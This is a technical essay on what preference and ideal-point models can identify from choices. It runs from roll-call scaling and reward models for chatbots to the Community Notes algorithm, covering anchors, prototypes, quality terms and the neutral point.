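The shape of the utility function can matter for how people use the estimated positions, even if it barely changes the positions themselves. Carroll and colleagues simulated a legislature of 101 members in which a party leader at −0.5 tries to move a policy away from 0, the median member's position, and a president at 0.5 can veto the bill. Because random influences also affect votes, the leader succeeds about a third of the time under either Gaussian or quadratic utility. But the successful bills are closer to what the leader wants under Gaussian utility, because members at the far end object less strongly to a large change than they would under quadratic utility.

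A similar difference would arise in reward learning. If the user at 10 picks the response at 0 over the one at 1, the training penalty is 19 under squared distance but only 0.69 under the Gaussian. A single careless click by a distant user can therefore move a squared-distance map as much as many ordinary choices. Squared distance is more useful when a developer later trains a chatbot for this user. Moving a response from 0 to 1 raises the squared-distance reward by 19 but the Gaussian reward by only 0.0003, so under the Gaussian a chatbot that starts far from what the user wants would get almost no signal about how to improve. A developer might reasonably learn ideal points from choices with a flatter curve, such as the Gaussian, and then use squared distance to train the chatbot towards them.

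A learned f can correct part of the problem. If nobody cares about the difference between 5,000 and 5,100 words, training can place those answers close together, and squared distance no longer implies a strong preference between them. But f gives each response the same position for every user. If some users care about that difference, a one-dimensional map has to keep the two answers apart, and the model will overstate how much the difference matters to the user who wanted 150 words.

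## Which parts of the fitted map the data determine

Because f is learned, training can move the responses around the map and move the users to match. Very different maps can therefore give exactly the same choice probabilities, and more data will not help to choose between them. Researchers who scale roll-call votes met this problem first and worked out how much of a map is set by convention rather than by the data.

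### What votes leave open

For each bill, the log-odds of a yes vote are a weighted sum of the member's coordinates minus a constant. Suppose the log-odds for one bill are 2 × (first coordinate) + (second coordinate) − 1. Member A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 3), so their log-odds are −1, 1 and 2. If we multiply everyone's first coordinate by 5 and divide the bill's first weight by 5, B moves to (5, 0), but B's log-odds are still 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1, and the other members' log-odds don't change either. We can rescale every bill's first weight this way, because the positions of its yes and no outcomes are also unknown, and some pair of positions always produces the new weights. A's nearest neighbour is B on the first map and C on the second, and we cannot determine from the votes which map is right.

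Clinton and colleagues state the general rule that multiplying the members' positions by any invertible matrix, and the bills' weights by its inverse, leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. Their explanation, that shifts and rotations preserve distances, is true but understates the problem, because invertible matrices also include stretches and shears, which change distances. On a single line, the votes still determine the members' order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not which end is the left. With more dimensions, we can compare the sizes of gaps only if they run in the same direction.

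A matrix of this kind has d² entries and a shift has d, so researchers have to fix d² + d = d(d + 1) numbers before the votes can determine the rest. Douglas Rivers proved in 2003 that ideal-point models need this many restrictions, which is two in one dimension, six in two dimensions and 420 in 20. Each member has d coordinates, so fixing the positions of d + 1 members supplies exactly the number required.

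These fixed members are called anchors. On a line, Clinton and colleagues suggest putting Edward Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at 1. A score of 0.5 then means only that a senator is three-quarters of the way from Kennedy to Helms. In a plane, the three anchors must not lie on one line. If they did, we could stretch the map at right angles to that line without moving any of them. In *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior*, a study of the Colombian Senate, Luque and Sosa (2021) recommend anchors whose political patterns are known and clearly different.

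Researchers can instead require the members' positions to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On a line, this leaves only the choice of which end is the left. In a plane, fixing the two means, two variances and the covariance imposes only five of the six restrictions required, so the map can still rotate.

Jackman achieves much the same with his normal prior and counts eight equivalent maps in two dimensions, because each axis can be reversed and the two can be swapped. This looks like an undercount, because the prior is the same in every direction. If the prior on the bills' weights is also the same in every direction, turning the map by 10 degrees changes neither the prior nor the fit. His remedy also works for these rotations. He assumes that support for a reference bill rises with the first coordinate and doesn't depend on the second. This fixes the angle and leaves only the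 direction of the second axis open, which another reference bill can settle. The meaning of the axes therefore depends on what the researcher assumes about those bills.

Even with the members anchored, a bill's two outcomes can slide together along the cutting line or plane without changing the fit. In d dimensions, the two outcomes have 2d coordinates, but the votes determine only d weights and one constant. Even if we know how noisy the vote was, d − 1 numbers remain undetermined, which is none on a line, one in a plane and 19 in 20 dimensions.

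### Scale and noise

The data determine the size of a map only relative to the amount of noise in people's choices. Doubling every position quadruples all squared distances, and if the noise also quadruples, every probability stays the same. Luque and Sosa therefore fix the noise at 1, and the logistic curve in the ideal-point version of Bradley–Terry fixes it implicitly. In *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, Canen and Ramsay (2023) show that ordinary logistic regression has the same limitation, since the data determine each coefficient only relative to the noise.

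When the noise is fixed by convention, a larger map can just mean that the annotators were more careful. If clearer instructions from a developer doubled every log-odds, all the fitted distances would grow by a factor of √2, including the distance between two groups of users whose disagreement had not changed.

Some reward models are designed to estimate the noise as well. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study models that give each response a mean reward and a standard deviation, to distinguish a response that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre. If two responses have means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, people choose the first 92% of the time. They also choose it 92% of the time if the means are 20 and 0 and the standard deviations are 10, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the means and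 standard deviations.

They prove that two thresholds can determine the mean and standard deviation of a response's reward when that reward is normally distributed. Annotators, or another source of labels, also judge whether each response exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Its mean reward must be 1, because half of its rewards lie above 1. Its standard deviation must also be 1, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean.

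In their experiments, Fang and colleagues take the threshold labels from other reward models or from language-model judges. These labels still determine the scale, but the resulting standard deviations describe human disagreement only as well as the labels do.

### If tastes may be lopsided

The models so far assume that utility falls off equally on both sides of the ideal point, at the same rate for everyone. Kalandrakis (2006), in *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points*, drops this assumption and requires only that each member's utility is strictly concave. This means that utility falls more and more steeply away from a single peak, but it may fall much faster on one side than the other. He proves that if the bills' positions are unknown, any ideal points can explain any votes without error, even in one dimension.

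A simplified version of his construction shows how. The two outcomes of each bill lie on opposite sides of all the members, and each new bill's outcomes lie further out than the last's. For example, passage is at 1 and failure at −1 for the first bill, and at 2 and −2 for the second. A member with an ideal point at −0.5 is closer to failure both times. But if this member minds a move to the left ten times as much as a move to the right, the member's utility is −(x + 0.5)² to the right of the ideal point and −10(x + 0.5)² to the left. Passage of the first bill then has a utility of −2.25, against −2.5 for failure. For the second bill, passage has a utility of −6.25, against −22.5 for failure, so the member votes yes both times. If the member had opposed the second bill, we could have made the utility curve drop sharply between 1 and 2. Because each further bill's outcomes lie outside all the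 earlier ones, we can always make the curve steeper on whichever side the member rejects.

Kalandrakis illustrates the result with six US senators whose positions W-NOMINATE had estimated from 675 roll calls. He moves the most liberal and the most conservative senators together to the far left, and the two most moderate to the far right. By his theorem, this map can also fit all 675 votes perfectly.

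The nested construction needs new outcomes for every vote, whereas the same chatbot response may appear in several comparisons. Reusing responses does little to restrict the ideal points once the map has a second dimension. Kalandrakis (2008), in *Rationalizable Voting*, shows that two dimensions are always enough to reconcile voting records with arbitrary ideal points. If all the responses lie on a large circle around the users, no response lies between others, so a concave utility can rank them in any order. The limit on how many rankings a plane allows therefore disappears if utility can fall faster in some directions than in others.

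The standard maps may still be right. Canen and Ramsay stress that identification is always relative to a model, and a model with squared distances identifies members' positions once there are enough anchors. An arbitrary map would require 100 senators to have tastes that are lopsided in a particular way, which is hard to believe, but the votes cannot rule it out. The positions therefore depend on the assumption about utility as well as on the votes.

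A less rigid assumption may be enough. According to *Identification of a Semiparametric Item Response Model*, individual positions are identified even if the curve linking positions to answers has an unknown shape, provided that all individuals and items share it. So it seems to matter more that people have the same curve than that the curve is quadratic. This fits the finding that Gaussian and quadratic utility place legislators in nearly the same positions.

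Choices become informative again when we know the positions of the options. Kalandrakis shows that, on a line, the rejected option cannot lie between a person's ideal point and the option they chose. Someone who prefers a 300-word answer to both a 100-word and a 500-word answer must therefore have an ideal length between 100 and 500 words, even if their preferences aren't symmetric around that ideal. If we assume symmetry, the range narrows to between 200 and 400 words.

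Henry and Mourifié tested the distance model by checking whether individuals' votes in three US national elections were consistent with choosing the nearest candidate. They strongly rejected the model in all three elections.

### When the features of responses are known

Reward models start from the text of a response, so its features are known in advance, but the model must still learn how much each feature counts. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) estimates this together with one user's ideal point. Its metric, a matrix M of weights, determines how much each feature adds to the distance from that point and how features interact. For example, a shopper who likes one material in a $50 shoe may want another in a $200 shoe.

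They prove that, for a given metric, a user's ideal point is identified only if every feature and combination of features has some weight. If formality has no weight, how formal the user would like answers to be cannot be inferred from their choices, but it also doesn't affect the predictions. They also note that error-free choices determine the metric only up to a constant factor, because doubling all the weights changes neither the rankings nor the ideal point.

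Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, extend the model to N users who share a metric but have their own ideal points. With a logistic curve, it becomes:

log-odds that user i prefers a to b = bᵀMb − aᵀMa + 2u_iᵀM(a − b)

Here a and b are the feature vectors of the two responses. Each comparison gives a linear equation if we treat Mu_i as the unknown instead of u_i. The metric has D = d(d + 1)/2 independent entries and each user adds d unknowns, so recovering them all exactly for N users takes at least D + dN comparisons. It also takes at least D + d + 1 items, because comparisons depend only on differences between items, and n items provide only n − 1 independent differences.

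With two features, such as length and formality, D is 3. Suppose one user compares five answers with a standard answer at (0, 0), and we know the exact log-odds.

| Position of the answer (length, formality) | Log-odds of preferring it to the standard answer |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −3 |
| (0, 1) | −2 |
| (0, −1) | −6 |
| (1, 1) | −1 |

The first two log-odds add up to −2, and their difference is 4. The sum is minus twice the weight on length, so the weight is 1. The difference is four times the weight multiplied by the user's ideal length, so the ideal length is also 1. In the same way, the next two log-odds give a weight of 4 on formality and an ideal formality of 0.25. If length and formality don't interact, the log-odds for the last answer should be the sum of those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). That sum is −1, which matches the table.

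That makes six items and five comparisons, which are the minimum numbers of each. A second user needs only two more comparisons because the metric is already known, so 100 users need 203 in total. A 768-dimensional embedding, however, needs at least 296,065 items.

Canal and colleagues derive these minimums for ideal conditions, in which users report exactly how much nearer one item is than another. Real users only choose between items, and we would learn the exact log-odds of each choice only if they repeated it endlessly. Even with enough comparisons, a poor selection of pairs can leave the metric undetermined.

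### Why a learned map brings the freedom back

Canal and colleagues keep the features fixed, and PAL-A with a linear f is close to their setup. If f multiplies an embedding by a matrix A, the metric is AᵀA. When the choices determine that metric, they also determine the map, except for rotations, reflections and shifts.

A neural network has more freedom, because it can give responses coordinates unrelated to the differences between users. In the earlier example, the terse, medium and long responses are at 0, 1 and 2, and so are the three users. A second map places the users at (3, 0), (4, 0) and (5, 0), and the responses at (0, 0), (1, 2.45) and (2, 3.46). This moves the users three units to the right relative to the responses and spreads the responses out in a new direction.

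| | Squared distances to terse, medium and long, first map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 0, 1, 4 | 9, 10, 13 |
| Second user | 1, 0, 1 | 16, 15, 16 |
| Third user | 4, 1, 0 | 25, 22, 21 |

Each user's squared distances have grown by a constant (9, 15 or 21, depending on the user), so every choice probability is unchanged. On the second map, all three users are to the right of all three responses. A reader would conclude that they all want longer answers than the chatbot gives, though the first user likes the terse response best.

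The extra coordinate can compensate for stretches and shears as well as shifts. If f is flexible enough and has one dimension to spare, the choices determine the users' positions only up to the same changes that votes allow. Access to the text doesn't prevent this, because the network can turn the text into whatever coordinates the second map requires. (PAL-A passes the users' positions through f too, but its prototypes need not coincide with any response, so a flexible network can still put the users where this map needs them.)

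In practice, training tends to produce some of these maps rather than others, for example because of the network's starting values or a penalty on large weights. This tendency does not come from the user's choices, so it is not evidence of the user's position.

### Embeddings of equal length

Ideal points can also be undetermined when the features are fixed. Many embedding models, including those in the study of written opinions, scale every vector to a norm of 1. Take any metric M and add c times the identity matrix, which raises the weight of every feature by c. This adds the same amount, c, to aᵀMa and to bᵀMb, so the two additions cancel. To keep the remaining term of the log-odds unchanged, we only have to move each ideal point to:

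new u_i = (M + cI)⁻¹Mu_i

If M is the identity and the user is at (1, 0), doubling the metric to 2I moves the ideal point to (0.5, 0), and shrinking it to 0.1I moves the ideal point to (10, 0). All three versions give the same probabilities for all responses of norm 1, so the data don't determine whether the user would be happiest with a response like the existing ones or with one ten times as extreme. If the features have unequal weights, adding the same amount to both weights also changes the direction of the ideal point. For example, with weights of 1 and 4, adding 1 to both moves a user at (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.8).

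Xu and Davenport's constant factor is harmless because it multiplies all the log-odds without moving the ideal point. Here the log-odds stay fixed, so the ideal point has to move.

One response with a different norm would be enough to distinguish the identity metric with an ideal point at (1, 0) from the metric 2I with an ideal point at (0.5, 0). If the user compares a response at (1, 0) with one at (0, 0), the first model predicts that the user picks the response at (1, 0) 73% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. But an embedding model that normalizes its output gives every response the same norm, so it never places one at (0, 0).

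Canal and colleagues' recovery result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the items are drawn from a distribution spread over the whole space, and the surface of a sphere has no volume. The theorems in *PAL* do assume items on a sphere, but they bound the error in predicting choices. That error is the same for all these metrics, so the theorems don't show that the ideal points are right. A developer can choose one metric by convention, for instance by fixing the sum of its weights, as long as nobody treats the resulting ideal points as determined by the data.

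### Prototypes and types of user

Suppose we do know the users' ideal points, at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on a line, and want to express each as a weighted average of two prototypes. Many pairs of prototypes would work.

| User's ideal point | Weights on prototypes at 0 and 1 | Weights on prototypes at 0.3 and 0.7 | Weights on prototypes at −1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 75% and 25% | 53% and 47% |
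| 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| 0.6 | 40% and 60% | 25% and 75% | 47% and 53% |

The first user is mostly one type in the third column and an almost even mixture in the last. Both descriptions give the same predictions, so even unlimited choices from these users could not show which is correct. With three prototypes, any triangle in the same plane that contains all the users can give the same predictions.

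*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which uses PAL for comparison, describes the prototypes as capturing "fundamental preference profiles". They may do so, but a successful fit is not evidence that they do. Its implementation of PAL also calls the user's vector an ideal point but calculates the reward as an inner product. This makes the positions even less determined, because stretching the response vectors and shrinking the user vectors to match leaves every reward unchanged.

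One remedy is to assume that each prototype has at least one user who matches it exactly. The prototypes must then be the corners of the region that the users occupy, so on the line above they would be at 0.4 and 0.6. But this means the most extreme users alone determine where the prototypes are, and some of them will look extreme only because of a few careless choices. In PAL, users can only come close to matching a prototype exactly.

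Another remedy is to choose the prototypes that enclose all the users in the smallest possible region. On a line this gives the same answer as pure types, but with three prototypes, more than one triangle may be the smallest. Suppose four users are at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The smallest triangles that enclose them have an area of 2. One has corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and another has corners at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2). The user at (0, 0) is a pure type in the first triangle and an even mixture of two types in the second, while the user at (1, 0) is an even mixture in the first and a pure type in the second.

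PAL-B narrows the possibilities by requiring every prototype to have a norm of 1. With two prototypes, the users' vectors for a given prompt lie on the segment between them. The line through this segment meets the sphere of vectors with norm 1 at only two points, which must be the prototypes. So if the choices determine the users' vectors, and these vectors are not all the same, the choices also determine the prototypes. With three prototypes, the plane through the users' vectors meets the sphere in a circle, and the prototypes form a triangle with its corners on that circle. If the users' vectors are bunched in the middle of the triangle, we can rotate it some way around the circle and still enclose them all. A range of prompts may rule out such rotations, because each user's weights must stay the same while the angles between the prototypes change from prompt to prompt.

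Even with two prototypes, the constraint fails if all responses are zero on some coordinate. Suppose the prototypes are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a user has weights of 60% and 40%, so the user's vector is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Prototypes at (0.75, 0.25, 0.61) and (0.25, 0.75, 0.61) also have norms of 1. With weights of 70% and 30%, the user's vector becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0.61). Its third number multiplies a zero in every response, so no reward changes. The norm constraint stops the prototypes from moving outside the sphere but still lets them move closer together, as long as they enclose the users. With 512 dimensions, the experiment with Reddit summaries could easily include such a coordinate.

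### When only the predictions matter

All of these maps make the same predictions, so for many purposes it doesn't matter which one a developer uses. Any of them can be used to choose between two responses for a user, or to measure how often a model predicts choices correctly. Training a chatbot on the reward is also safe, as far as this problem goes. When two maps give the same log-odds for every pair of responses to a prompt, their rewards differ only by a constant for each user, which doesn't affect which responses training favours. Kalandrakis similarly concedes that a map can be a good summary of who votes with whom, whatever the members' ideals are.

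The reply fails when people use the positions themselves. Canal and colleagues suggest that, in some applications, a generative model could create an item exactly at a user's ideal point. With embeddings of norm 1, that point could be at (0.5, 0), (1, 0) or (10, 0), and the system might produce something different for each. A researcher might also measure polarization by the distances between users, or pick a panel of users who are far apart. Stretching one axis can change both results without changing any prediction. Telling a user that they are "75% type A" has no basis unless something other than the fit determines the prototypes.

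It also fails for responses unlike any in the data. Two maps may give the same predictions for every vector the current embedding model can produce, but different predictions once a developer changes how the model scales its vectors, as with the 73% and 50% above. A developer who averages rewards over users also assumes that a large reward means a user cares a lot, when it may only mean that the user chooses consistently.

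Canen and Ramsay describe a comparable problem in a much simpler setting. When political scientists regress a party's vote share on a characteristic of a district, they may read the coefficient as the slope of the best-fitting line, as voters' preferences for the party, or as the effect of a policy that would change the characteristic. The estimate is the same number under all three readings. Someone deciding on the policy has to choose a reading before using the estimate, although a forecaster does not.

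### Checking a fitted map

Developers can find out which features of a map are stable by training the model several times:

1. Start each run from different random values, and discard the runs that predict held-out choices clearly worse than the others.
2. Align the remaining maps by applying the same kinds of changes that the choices leave open.
3. Report only the features on which the aligned maps agree.

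The second step depends on the model.

| Model | Changes to allow when aligning maps | What can then be compared |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on a single line | Shifts, reversal and rescaling | Members' order and the relative gaps between them |
| Votes in several dimensions, or a distance reward with a flexible f | Shifts, rotations, reflections, stretches and shears | Gaps in the same direction, and whether one person lies between others |
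| Distance reward with a linear f and items of varied norms | Shifts, rotations and reflections | All distances, if the items and comparisons suffice |

For the second row, a developer should align the users' positions and apply the resulting transformation only to users, since the responses may have moved separately. The alignment also needs clearly more than d + 1 users, because stretches and shears can line up d + 1 users perfectly whatever their positions are, for the same reason that d + 1 anchors are enough to fix a map. With 20 dimensions, a perfect match between 21 users in two runs is therefore not evidence that the runs agree.

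Agreement between runs can also come from the training procedure. A penalty on large weights may push every run towards the same one of many equivalent maps, and a degenerate solution can look the same in every run. A quick additional test is to change one fitted map by hand, for instance by stretching an axis or moving the prototypes further apart, in a way that preserves its predictions. If a conclusion changes, the choices did not support it.

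Suppose two runs of a distance reward with a flexible f place four users along a single line. The first run puts them at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the second at 4, 3, 2 and 0. Multiplying the second set by −0.2 and adding 0.9 gives the first set, so the users' order and relative gaps are the same in both runs. But the medium response is level with the third user in the first run, at 0.5, and with the second user in the second run, at 3. Both runs predict the same choices. To find out who likes the medium response best, the developer should compare each user's predicted rewards and ignore who is closest to it on the map.

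## Separating shared quality from personal position

A distance reward can record that a response is good only by placing it near the people who chose it. But some responses are better for everyone. In the PRISM example, one answer correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa as president of South Africa and the other didn't, and that matters to users who like short answers as much as to users who like long ones.

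Donald Stokes raised this problem in 1963, in a critique of spatial models of elections. He distinguished position issues, on which voters want different things, from valence issues, on which they all want the same thing and judge which party is more likely to deliver it. Corruption was an important issue in the 1952 US presidential election, but nobody favoured it, so voters could not be placed along a line from one side to the other. Later models therefore gave each candidate a valence score that is the same for every voter. John Londregan's 2000 book on the Chilean Senate did the same for legislative proposals, so that a proposal could win votes on its merits from senators who would otherwise oppose it.

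In reward learning, we can add a quality term q(x) for each response:

log-odds that user i prefers a to b = −‖u_i − f(a)‖² + ‖u_i − f(b)‖² + q(a) − q(b)

### What happens without the term

In the earlier example, terse, medium and long responses are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and three users are at the same positions. If only the medium response is correct, and this adds 3 to its reward for every user, the log-odds that the users prefer medium to terse rise from −1, 1 and 3 to 2, 4 and 6.

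A distance model without a quality term can reproduce all the users' choice probabilities exactly, but only by changing the map.

| | True position | Position without a quality term |
|---|---|---|
| Terse response | 0 | −1 |
| Medium response | 1 | 1 |
| Long response | 2 | 3 |
| First user | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second user | 1 | 1 |
| Third user | 2 | 1.5 |

The model now places the users half as far apart as they are, and all of them closest to the medium response. As a result, it can mispredict their preferences for new answers. If the chatbot writes a terse answer that is also correct, the first user will prefer it to the medium one 73% of the time. But if f places answers by their length, it gives the new answer the same position as the old terse one, −1, and the model predicts only a 12% chance that the user will prefer it.

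A second dimension can solve this. If the model puts all users at 0 on the new coordinate and the two incorrect responses at √3, each user's squared distance to those responses grows by 3, and the positions on the first coordinate can stay the same. The model will also predict choices about the new answer correctly, as long as f can detect that it is correct. The drawback is that distances on the map now mix differences in length with differences in correctness.

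Some reward models can represent quality without a separate term. In LoRe, each user's reward is a weighted average of K shared functions. Adding the same function to all K of them adds it to every user's reward, because the weights sum to one. PAL-A's weights also sum to one, but they average positions instead of rewards, so PAL-A can represent quality only through the map.

### When a majority's taste looks like quality

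Adding a quality term creates a different problem. Multiplying out the squares gives:

log-odds that user i prefers a to b = 2⟨u_i, f(a) − f(b)⟩ + (q(a) − ‖f(a)‖²) − (q(b) − ‖f(b)‖²)

If each response's quality q is a free parameter, the choices don't determine it separately from the response's squared norm, which Blair and colleagues suggested might itself capture quality. The model is then an inner-product reward with a constant for each response, and the choices no longer determine the users' ideal points.

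For instance, if we move every user γ units to the left on a line and add 2γ × f(x) to the quality of each response x, no choice probability changes. If position stands for length, we cannot tell from the data whether users want longer answers or longer answers are better.

Modellers usually separate shared quality from personal position by convention, often by putting the average user at zero. Suppose terse and long responses are equally good, nine users in ten have an ideal point at 2, and the tenth has one at 0. The log-odds of preferring long to terse are 4 for each of the nine and −4 for the tenth, for an average of 3.2. An inner-product model with the average user at zero therefore gives the long response a constant 3.2 higher than the terse one. If the two groups were the same size, the constants would be equal, even though the responses would be the same, so the model counts the majority's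 taste as quality.

Roll-call models avoid part of this problem because each bill already has its own constant. In the earlier example of a bill with outcomes at 0 and 1, the log-odds of a yes vote were 2u_i − 1. If passage also has a quality advantage of 1, they become 2u_i. The cutting point moves from 0.5 to 0, but the members' positions don't change. However, a bill with no quality advantage and outcomes at −0.5 and 0.5 would give the same log-odds, so the votes don't show whether members supported the bill for its position or its merits. Londregan used information about who had made each proposal to help locate the proposals.

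### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, depends on separating quality from position. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and others rate the notes as helpful or not. An algorithm then publishes the notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm, which they developed at Twitter, as X was then called. It predicts the rating that rater i gives note x as:

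predicted rating = μ + b_i + q_x + u_i × v_x

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, b_i is how generous the rater is, and q_x is the note's intercept, used as its quality score. The last two numbers, called factors, represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when they have the same sign. This is an inner-product reward with a quality term, so u_i here is a direction and a strength, not an ideal point.

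The algorithm labels a note helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

The algorithm fits the numbers by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as large, the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible. For example, suppose five raters all find a note helpful, and the constant and the rater's intercept add up to 0.5 for each of them. If we hold the raters' numbers fixed, the note's best-fitting values depend on who the five raters are.

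| Raters who found the note helpful | Note's intercept | Note's factor |
|---|---|---|
| Five with a factor of 1 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Three with a factor of 1, two with −1 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Five with a factor of 0 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The note passes the threshold in the second and third rows but not in the first. When all the raters are on the same side, their ratings cannot show whether they like the note for its quality or its viewpoint, so the penalties determine how much is attributed to each. With equal penalties, the intercept in the first row would be about 0.25.

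A factor of 0 may mean that a rater is neutral or that the algorithm has little data on them. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the penalty keeps a new rater's factor near zero until enough ratings accumulate. Until then, the algorithm treats the new rater as neutral, and neutral raters' ratings count most towards quality.

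To guard against unreliable raters, the original algorithm ignored people with fewer than ten ratings. After a first fit, it also dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of the remaining raters, and the algorithm then refitted the model.

### Did people outside the programme find the notes helpful?

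Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on random samples of Twitter users who weren't in the programme. In December 2021 they compared several algorithms with an older rule, which selected notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful. People who saw a note selected by the older rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw only the post. The reduction was 41% for notes selected by the new algorithm. Democrats found the new algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the baselines' notes, and Republicans about 10 points.

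In a second survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction in agreement was only 26%. The researchers had used the first survey to choose the algorithm, which probably inflated that survey's result. But the second survey also included notes that scored too low for publication, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

In the second survey, 64% of respondents found the selected notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. Together the surveys are good evidence that the algorithm finds notes with broader appeal than a simple vote does, but they don't establish that the intercept is free of viewpoint. The remaining gap between the parties could come from the raters' views, the topics of the notes, or Republicans' greater distrust of fact-checks in general.

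The core of the algorithm has changed little since then. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reproduces it from the published code with the same formula, penalties and thresholds. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that X has added models for particular topics and groups of raters. The system also now requires a note's factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly partisan notes even if their intercept is high.

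Andreou and Sirivianos also fitted a one-factor version of the basic model to the public ratings and compared the results with X's decisions. If we pick one note that X published and one that it rejected, the published note has the higher intercept 99.3% of the time, so it matters a great deal what the intercept measures.

### Where the neutral point lies

*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) examines when the intercept recovers a note's true quality. The paper assumes that ratings follow the algorithm's formula and that a rater with a factor of 0 is truly neutral, so that their ratings rank notes by quality. Even then, we can subtract γ from every rater's factor and add γ × v_x to every note's intercept without changing any rating.

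In their example, note A has a quality of 0.8 and a factor of −1, while note B has a quality of 0.6 and a factor of 1. Moving the neutral point to the right by γ lowers A's quality by γ and raises B's by the same amount, so B overtakes A once γ exceeds 0.1. If the three raters have factors of −0.5, 0 and 2, their average factor is 0.5. Setting the neutral point there gives A a quality of 0.3 and B a quality of 1.1, which are the notes' average ratings. Since every choice of γ fits the ratings equally well, no method that uses only ratings can always recover the right order.

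The algorithm's penalties determine which answer it returns. The penalty on raters' factors is smallest when the factors average zero, so it pulls the neutral point towards the average rater. The penalty on intercepts pulls the other way, because moving the neutral point adds a multiple of each note's factor to its intercept, which spreads the intercepts out. Gamba and colleagues prove that, as both penalties become small, the neutral point settles between the truly neutral rater and the average one. The proof assumes that a note's quality is unrelated to its viewpoint.

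In their simulations with equal penalties, the neutral point moved about halfway to the average rater when that rater was only slightly biased. If we put the five-to-one penalties of Community Notes into their formula and change nothing else, it moves only about a sixth of the way. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts to avoid publishing poor notes, but it may also limit the influence of a majority.

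This protection assumes that neither side's notes are better on average. If one side's notes are better, a very heavy penalty on intercepts shifts the neutral point until the intercepts no longer show the difference, and the algorithm treats a real difference in quality as a difference in taste. The algorithm needs some assumption of this kind because the ratings contain no separate information about which side is right.

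There may also be no neutral viewpoint. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a platform could then openly choose whose standards should define quality. They left the deployed system's filters and extra models out of their analysis and tested it on simulated ratings, so their results can't show how biased the intercepts on X are.

### If raters judge by distance

The Community Notes formula assumes an inner product. Gamba and colleagues also simulated raters who judge notes by squared distance, and found that the algorithm then failed to recover quality even when the average rater was neutral.

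This may be because the reward −(u_i − v_x)² contains the term −v_x², which is the same for every rater, so the algorithm adds it to the note's intercept. A note at 0 then gets an intercept one point higher than an equally good note at 1 or −1. If people judge notes by how close they are to their own views, the intercept measures moderation as well as quality. Readers may well want moderate notes, but a correct note can also take a clear side.

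### Who rated what

The split also depends on which raters judge which notes. Even if we know the neutral point and the raters' factors, we can separate a note's intercept from its factor only if at least two of its raters have different factors. Otherwise the penalty determines the split, as in the first row of the table above.

Raters don't choose notes at random. Wojcik and colleagues report that people find most of the notes they rate while browsing Twitter, so followers of an author are more likely to rate notes on that author's posts. *Birdwatch* also cites research suggesting that contributors tend to rate content from the opposing political side. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Andreou and Sirivianos simulate raters who favour notes from their own side when choosing what to rate. They conclude from these simulations that many helpful notes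 never appear, that biased raters can change the outcome considerably, and that even a small coordinated group can influence which notes X publishes.

After adjusting for viewpoint, the algorithm gives every rater the same influence on a note's quality. Goyal and colleagues propose replacing q_x with ρ_i × q_x, where ρ_i measures how closely a rater's judgements follow the estimated quality of notes. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the original algorithm's accuracy on heavily rated notes. The data included no independent measure of quality, so the new estimates settle faster but are not necessarily closer to the truth.

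This version does not determine the neutral point either, because adding γ × v_x to each note's quality and subtracting γ × ρ_i from each rater's factor still leaves all predictions unchanged. If the estimated quality already leans towards the majority, giving more weight to raters who agree with it will not reveal the error.

Information from outside the ratings can help separate quality from position. Gamba and colleagues suggest using examples labelled by experts, or features of the notes themselves, such as whether they cite sources. Expert labels set the neutral point at the experts' own viewpoint, so they replace one judgement about neutrality with another. Likewise, chatbot developers could measure part of the quality term separately, for instance by checking factual answers for accuracy, and learn only the rest from users' choices.

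### Training language models on the ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using the intercept to train language models that write notes in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft. The system would calculate the note's expected intercept from the predicted ratings and train the language model to raise it. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. People would still rate the finished notes, and their ratings would determine which ones appear.

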